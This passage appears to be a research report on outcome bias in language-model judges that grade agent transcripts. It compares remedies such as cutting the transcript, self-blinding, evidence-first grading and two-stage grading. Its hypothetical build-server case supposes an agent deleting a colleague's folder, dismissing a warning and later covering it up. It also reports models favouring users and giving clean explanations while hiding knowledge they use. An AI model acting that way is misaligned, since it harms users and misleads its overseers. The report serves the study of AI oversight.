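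Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of a test that detects 80% of cases but appears to detect 96% if its errors are moderately correlated with those of the reference test. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations of several statistical corrections for an imperfect reference, all of which performed poorly when the two tests' errors were correlated.

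Checks designed for language-model judges can also miss the problem, because a test that compares a judge only with people cannot reveal an error that both make. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. In one simulation, the researchers gave the judge and the people the same bias, and the pass rates matched those in the basic simulation.

Human labels can expose a judge's outcome bias only if the labellers read no further than the action being judged. Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's scores and notes from 80 conversations before two people labelled them independently. This stopped the labellers from copying the judge, but they still read each conversation to the end, so the outcome could have influenced their labels too.

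### How a judgment rule changes the gap between agents

Even when the judge makes no errors, the measured gap between two models can depend on the rule it applies. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) kept the transcripts fixed and changed only the rule. Two agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had each attempted the same 300 web tasks. The judge decided either whether the task had probably succeeded (the prediction rule) or whether the record supported success (the certification rule).

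With a judge called Astra, which saw the action log and the final screenshot, Claude's success rate fell from 26.67% under prediction to 14.50% under certification, while Qwen's fell from 18.33% to 13.17%. Claude's lead therefore shrank from 8.33 percentage points to 1.33, although neither agent's behaviour had changed. The lead shrank in all five combinations of judge and evidence that the researchers tried, but in two the change was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

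A further test, in which the judge could also answer "unresolved", helps to explain the difference. The judge gave that verdict for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's, so a stricter rule for doubtful runs lowered Claude's success rate more. Rubrics that treat realised harm differently could similarly affect comparisons of misbehaviour rates, because a rule that counts harm will raise the rate more for the agent whose runs cause more of it. This is an inference from a study of task success, which did not measure misconduct or vary the outcomes.

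The choice of reference mattered even more than the judge's rule. Claude led by 10.67 points according to human experts, but by only 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' automatic checks. Someone comparing misbehaviour rates must similarly choose whether to count poor decisions or damage.

Wang and colleagues also found that correcting each agent's rate separately can make a comparison between agents less accurate. In one case, the rates based on raw verdicts were too low by 6.50 points for Qwen and 5.83 for Claude. These errors almost cancelled, so the difference between the two rates was wrong by only 0.67 points. After correction, Qwen's rate was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Both rates were closer to the truth, but the difference between them was now wrong by 6.89 points.

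They recommend estimating the difference directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks, while the judge grades every task:

estimated gap = labelled gap in the sample + weight × (judge's gap on all tasks − judge's gap in the sample)

The judge's verdicts are used only to correct for an unrepresentative sample. If outcome bias inflates the judge's gap by 10 points, it should do so in both the sample and the full set of tasks, so the inflation cancels on average. With 50 labelled pairs of runs, using a weight estimated from the same labels cut the mean squared error by 16.9% to 36.9% compared with using the labels alone. For misbehaviour, the labellers would again have to judge runs without seeing how they end, and each new pair of agents would need new labels.

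### Adding the outcome to a statistical model of the grader

Researchers can also estimate the judge's bias and the agents' behaviour in a single statistical model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes generalised linear models for this. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents the method as a way to assess a grader while also answering the main research question.

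A generalised linear model adds up the effects of several factors and converts the total into the probability of each possible grade. In the simplest version, the factors are who graded the answer and which model wrote it:

tendency towards a high grade = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Dubois and colleagues code the variables as +1 or −1, such as +1 for an automatic grader and −1 for a person. A negative β₁ means the automatic grader is stricter, and β₂ compares the two models after allowing for that. They then add terms for other biases, such as a grader's preference for its own model family. For length, they give each grader its own coefficient, which measures how strongly that grader responds to a longer answer.

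Such a model can also show why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which suggested substantial disagreement. Agreement rose sharply after the researchers adjusted for each grader's general strictness, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness. All their examples use simulated data, and none includes the outcome of a run.

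An outcome term could take the same form as the one for length:

tendency to flag = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(agent) + β₃(run) + β₄(grader) × bad ending

Here β₃ represents everything about a particular run up to the action, and β₄ measures how much a bad ending changes each grader's tendency to flag the run. In a model of yes-or-no flags, effects multiply the odds. In the worked example, a bad ending multiplies the odds of a flag by about eight for an acceptable run and by six for a violation, so a full model would also let β₄ depend on whether the run was a violation. If the researcher omitted the outcome, its effect would appear as a difference between the agents, and the high-loss agent's estimated odds of a flag would be 1.7 times the low-loss agent's.

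Including the term is not enough to measure the bias, because careless actions cause more losses. A judge that ignored outcomes completely would still flag more of the runs that ended badly. What β₄ means depends on the data:

| Data | What the judge's β₄ can show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, graded only by the judge | A mixture of outcome bias and real differences in conduct |
| The same runs, also graded by people who saw the endings | Only how much more the judge reacts to endings than people do |
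| The same runs, also graded by people who stopped at the action | The effect of the ending, if the judge and the people respond equally strongly to conduct |
| Outcome-swapped pairs | The effect of the ending on the same decision |

Human graders who read a transcript only up to the agent's action cannot react to the ending, so any link between their grades and the endings must come from the agent's conduct. The researcher can subtract that link from the link between the judge's grades and the endings. The difference could still be misleading if the judge is stricter about carelessness than the human graders are.

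Outcome-swapped pairs avoid this difficulty because each run appears with both endings and β₃ is the same in both. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) use a similar design for formatting in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, changing only the style of an answer and calculating the root-mean-square change in the judge's scores. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a study of outcomes would also need the average signed change. As before, the transcripts must be complete.

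A researcher could estimate β₄ from a few hundred swapped pairs and use that estimate in the model for the much larger set of ordinary runs. The pairs should include decisions by every agent in the comparison, because a loss may affect the judge's verdicts more in one agent's transcripts than in another's. If it does, a single β₄ for all agents would leave part of the bias in the estimated difference between them.

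## Tests of remedies

Statistical correction adjusts a measured misbehaviour rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. Someone who uses verdicts as training rewards, or who has to decide about a single run, needs better verdicts. A developer can hide the outcome from the judge, or show it and try to limit its influence. Researchers have tested versions of both approaches, but usually with some other cue that a judge should disregard, such as a person's race or the supposed author of a text.

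### Stopping the transcript at the action

The most direct remedy is to cut the transcript right after the action being graded. The judge would then read the same text for versions A and B of the build-server case, so the endings could not affect its grades. Tests need to measure how much useful information the cut removes.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured part of this drawback in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, using a simulated household where an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet. Six models scored actions in recorded runs by answering whether each action helped to achieve the goal. They scored each action once from the run up to that action and once from the whole run, without any label stating whether the run had succeeded.

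In one run, the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. When JEV, the judge that returns only scores and choices, saw the run only up to each action, it gave 0.79 out of 1 to putting the cold mug away and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole run, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. Hiding the later steps therefore made JEV undervalue a necessary one. But the task already said that the mug had to be hot, so a judge better at planning might not have needed to see the ending.

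The researchers then used JEV's scores as extra rewards while training a small agent. The table shows the share of household tasks the trained agent completed. An agent trained only on final results completed 72.8%.

| Question to JEV | JEV saw the run up to the action | JEV saw the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help to achieve the goal? | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 79.0% | 69.3% |

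Cutting the record lowered performance by 4.6 points with the first question but raised it by 9.7 with the second. When JEV could see the whole run, the second question had the same answer for every action, so its scores did little to distinguish the actions that had helped. On a simulated shopping site, the cut lowered performance by 4.8 points with the first question and made almost no difference with the second.

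Neither question applies the decision-time standard. An agent that looks for a mug in a likely cabinet and finds it empty has acted sensibly without making progress. The whole run shows which steps contributed, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it helps a judge decide which steps were reasonable. Judging steps by their contribution can conflict with judging whether they were reasonable. A grading prompt in *DENSE* (2026), which describes a way for agents to improve using their past runs, requires the judge to consider later events that undid an action or made it redundant, even if the action "looked reasonable locally".

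### What the cut hides

A judge that stops reading at the deletion cannot grade later conduct, such as a cover-up, but a developer can have a second judge read the rest of the transcript and grade only that conduct.

Later evidence about the decision itself is harder to replace. Suppose the agent writes an hour after the deletion that it had seen a message saying the folder was still in use, but assumed the message was out of date. If the message appears nowhere earlier in the transcript, a judge that stopped reading at the deletion would clear an agent that had dismissed a warning. This error is less likely if the developer exposes the agent's reasoning, because the agent may have mentioned the message there before it acted.

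A cut can also remove earlier material that the judge needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the material the answer had to be consistent with. In one case, an assistant said its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in any of three attempts. When given the sources, the judge pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

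On one benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the sources and 0.78 to 0.80 with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for the missing sources. Feedback from an uninformed judge could also make answers worse. In a test of instruction following, a model's answers satisfied 84% of the instructions at first, but only 70% after it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. When the model was simply asked to revise, it reached 87%.

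These tests left out material that the answer depended on, not information about later events. The results are therefore a reason to keep everything before the action, but they don't justify showing the ending. Removing every tool result from the build-server transcript would hide the folder's age as well as the loss, and one of the smaller judges that Yan and colleagues tested got worse without tool outputs.

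Correct extra information does not always help a judge. In a news summarisation test, Kumar and colleagues measured precision, the share of a judge's complaints that identify real errors. Giving the judge the source article improved precision, but placing a good reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that improvement.

Where a transcript is cut can also reveal the outcome. If a developer cuts only the runs that ended in a loss, and always at the command that caused it, the judge may infer that the last command did damage. The developer should cut harmless runs in the same way and choose the actions for review before looking at the results.

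### Consulting a copy that does not know

In self-blinding, a model that has been given biasing information puts the question to a fresh copy of itself without that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, in 65 scenarios. Each scenario had eight versions that gave the person's race and gender, and one that left both out.

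The researchers measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the blind version, using the log-odds of "yes". A difference of 3.85 on this scale changes the odds about 47-fold.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B, average distance | GPT-4.1, average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
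| Answer only from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All the instructions moved individual answers further from the blind ones, although the first two reduced some of the differences between groups and the redacted version removed the statistically significant ones. GPT-4.1 also became more inclined to say "yes" overall.

A judge of agents could react similarly if its prompt told it to pretend not to know about a loss. It might become more lenient in both A and B, which would close the gap between them but make its verdicts on careless agents less accurate. To detect this, a developer would have to compare both verdicts with one on a transcript that stops at the action.

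Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they did not know them, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% to 35% of cases and Qwen in 8% to 30%. GPT-4.1's prompts never named the person's race or gender, but 18% to 33% of them contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer from a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it and no longer significantly favoured any group.

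Self-blinding worked less well in 60 disputes where the user was one of the two parties. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The researchers interpret the difference as knowing favouritism, but a preference for answers that please the user would produce the same pattern even if the model could not recognise that preference. Each time the model overrides the blind copy's answer, there is still a record that a person can check.

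For the build server, software should prepare the blind copy's transcript, because a judge that wrote the prompt itself after reading version B might ask whether the agent should have deleted "a colleague's folder" when the original listing gave only a number. The researchers tested race, gender and the user's side of a dispute, all of which the model could safely disregard. But an outcome sometimes contains real evidence, so a judge that overrides its blind copy is not always biased.

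### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A judge that knows which answer it favours may select evidence to fit. Proof-Before-Preference is meant to prevent this by making the judge record its evidence first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared two summaries of the same document. The judge writes notes, with quotations, on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It cannot change these notes later and must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

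In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The researchers changed only the labels that said whether a language model or an older kind of program had written each one:

- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **True:** each summary had an initial label, although a language model had in fact written both.
- **Flipped:** the labels changed places.
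- **Placebo:** the labels were credible-looking badges with no information in them.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gave a verdict with the flipped labels, then saw the initial ones and could revise it.

Without labels, ordinary judges almost never called the paraphrases equal, while judges using Proof-Before-Preference did so 82% to 94% of the time. In the reveal-after condition, ordinary judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference.

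In the placebo condition, Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of changed verdicts moved towards the badge. This share was close to 100% for three of the ordinary judges and ranged from about zero to 63% with Proof-Before-Preference. The measure can exaggerate the problem, because a judge that changed only one verdict in a hundred would score 100% if that one moved towards the badge. The flipped labels gave little evidence for the remedy, since ordinary judges had hardly moved towards them.

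The study reports no confidence intervals. Its prompts also showed the judge the labels while it was writing its notes, so fixing the notes didn't keep the labels from influencing them. The judges may also have changed fewer verdicts because they had called most pairs a tie, which was the right answer for paraphrases but would not be for most agent decisions.

Stronger models did worse with a stricter version of the method. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judge 1,500 pairs of answers in two ways. The model either gave its evidence and verdict in a single call, or recorded the evidence in one call and gave the verdict in a second call that received only this record. With two calls, agreement with human preferences was 4.3 points lower for Claude and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5, and both models changed their verdicts more often when the answers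 appeared in the opposite order. The records sometimes omitted the criterion that had decided the human preference. Claude's explanations included it in 65.2% of cases with two calls, compared with 72.1% with one.

Neither experiment involved outcomes. Singh recommends giving the final judge the record in addition to the original material. In the build-server case, the judge should take notes before it learns of the loss, because knowing the ending could affect which details it writes down. It should still be able to reread the transcript up to the deletion when it gives its verdict.

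### Telling the judge to disregard the outcome

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has a poor record with people. It failed with Fischhoff's readers, and Christian and Mazor cite later studies in which neither explicit instructions nor incentives stopped people from being influenced by what they knew.

Models have a similar problem with outcomes they learned in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some of the questions in training, while the rest were about events that happened after training ended. Models that followed the instruction perfectly should have done about equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets.

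The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had probably seen the answers, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which had not. More than 98% of the models' written explanations contained no forbidden knowledge, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length. Cutting a transcript cannot remove this kind of knowledge either. For example, a judge may already know how developers fixed a public software bug that an agent is working on.

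An outcome in the prompt may be easier to set aside. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked recent models about 90 everyday situations. The models estimated how likely a result was, first without knowing what had happened, and then after reading that the result had occurred. The second time, they had to say what they would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an explicit instruction to set the result aside.

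Without the instruction, knowing the result raised estimates by 3.93 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. Both effects were below five points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. With the instruction, estimates made knowing the result were on average lower than those made without knowing it in all four formally tested model settings. This is the opposite of hindsight bias, so an instruction that lowers estimates may sometimes make them less accurate. The experiment measured probability estimates and did not test verdicts on decisions.

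*Lessons from Luck* contains the most relevant test of instructions. Models wrote lessons after runs with assigned outcomes. One revision to the instructions added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome". Another replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, and added that the model should say so if nothing needed to change. The model still saw the outcome in both cases.

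After the better tool failed by chance, agents chose the worse one 11.6% of the time. The added sentences lowered this rate to 7.5%, and the single instruction lowered it to 3.1%. The table gives the rates for the six models that the original lessons had clearly affected.

| Model | Original instruction | Added sentences | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
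| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Under a preregistered rule, a revision counted as reducing harm only if the 95% intervals for two related measures both showed a reduction. Both revisions met this rule on average across the eleven models. Among the six models in the table, the added sentences met it for three, and the single instruction met it for five (all but Mistral Large 4). The single instruction changed two things at once, so the study cannot show which change helped.

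Outcomes varied in these tests, but every failure was temporary and uninformative, so an instruction that made a model ignore all failures would have scored perfectly. On the build server, repeated losses should eventually make an agent ask before deleting old folders, but the study did not test whether the revised instructions would still allow that. It also tested models on writing lessons rather than judging transcripts, so a judge might respond differently to the same wording.

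### Two-stage grading

In two-stage grading, the judge first reads the transcript up to the action and records a verdict. It then reads the rest and can change the verdict only if it cites new evidence about what the agent knew or should have found out. This keeps the main advantage of cutting the transcript without losing later evidence about the decision.

Suppose the judge reads as far as the deletion, estimates a 5% risk of loss and calls the decision "acceptable". It then reads the rest of version B and wants to change the label to "honest error". Whether it may do so depends on its reason:

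| Reason for the change | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| A colleague lost the results. | No, because the loss came after the decision. |
| The agent admits that it had seen a message saying the folder was in use. | Yes, because this shows what the agent knew. |
| The colleague points to a list of protected folders on the server. | Yes, if the list existed then and the agent should have checked it. |
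| The folder had the colleague's name on it. | Not yet, because the judge had already seen the name. |

In the last case, the judge may have missed something important the first time, or the loss may have made an ordinary detail look like a warning. A fresh copy of the judge, given the transcript only up to the deletion, could assess the folder's name alongside details of other folders. If it also identifies the name as a reason to stop, the change in judgment is justified.

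The rule needs an exception for incomplete transcripts, where a loss can be weak evidence that the missing lines contained a warning. The judge should be able to report this possibility, but it would not be enough to find the agent at fault.

The same rule applies when the outcome is harmless. If the judge first finds that the agent recklessly deleted a folder labelled "do not delete", it cannot withdraw that finding just because nobody needed the folder. It can withdraw the finding if a later message shows that the user had already told the agent to disregard those labels.

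As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this procedure with outcomes in agent transcripts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a similar sequence, in which a judge gives a verdict, receives an analysis of its possible biases and then decides again, but the analysis concerns other biases and the second stage adds no new facts about the case. The reveal-after condition of Tapwal and colleagues does add information between two verdicts, but their judges had already seen misleading labels before the first.

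Two-stage grading could fail because the judge invents an acceptable reason for changing its verdict when the loss caused the change. This is a serious possibility because Li and colleagues found clean explanations alongside leaked knowledge. Software could check that the cited evidence exists and appears only after the cut, but not that it was the judge's real reason. The judge might also defend its first verdict against good evidence. The low revision rates under Proof-Before-Preference don't rule this out, because changing the verdict was never justified in that test.

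The second stage is worthwhile only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 endings contain new evidence that should change the verdict, the judge responds correctly to 4 of them, and its other 95 verdicts were already right. If the judge wrongly changes 5% of those 95, the lowest revision rate under Proof-Before-Preference, the second stage adds nearly 5 errors while correcting only 4. At the highest rate, 22%, it adds about 21 errors. If 20 endings contained new evidence and the judge responded correctly to 16, a 5% rate of wrong changes would add only 4 errors.

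A test would therefore need endings with and without real evidence. A researcher could add a version D to the experiment proposed earlier, with the same loss as B and a later message proving that the agent had read a warning missing from the transcript. The judge should change its verdict in D but not in B. The researcher should also compare the final verdicts with those from the first stage alone, since a developer whose transcripts rarely contain late evidence may do better using only the first stage.
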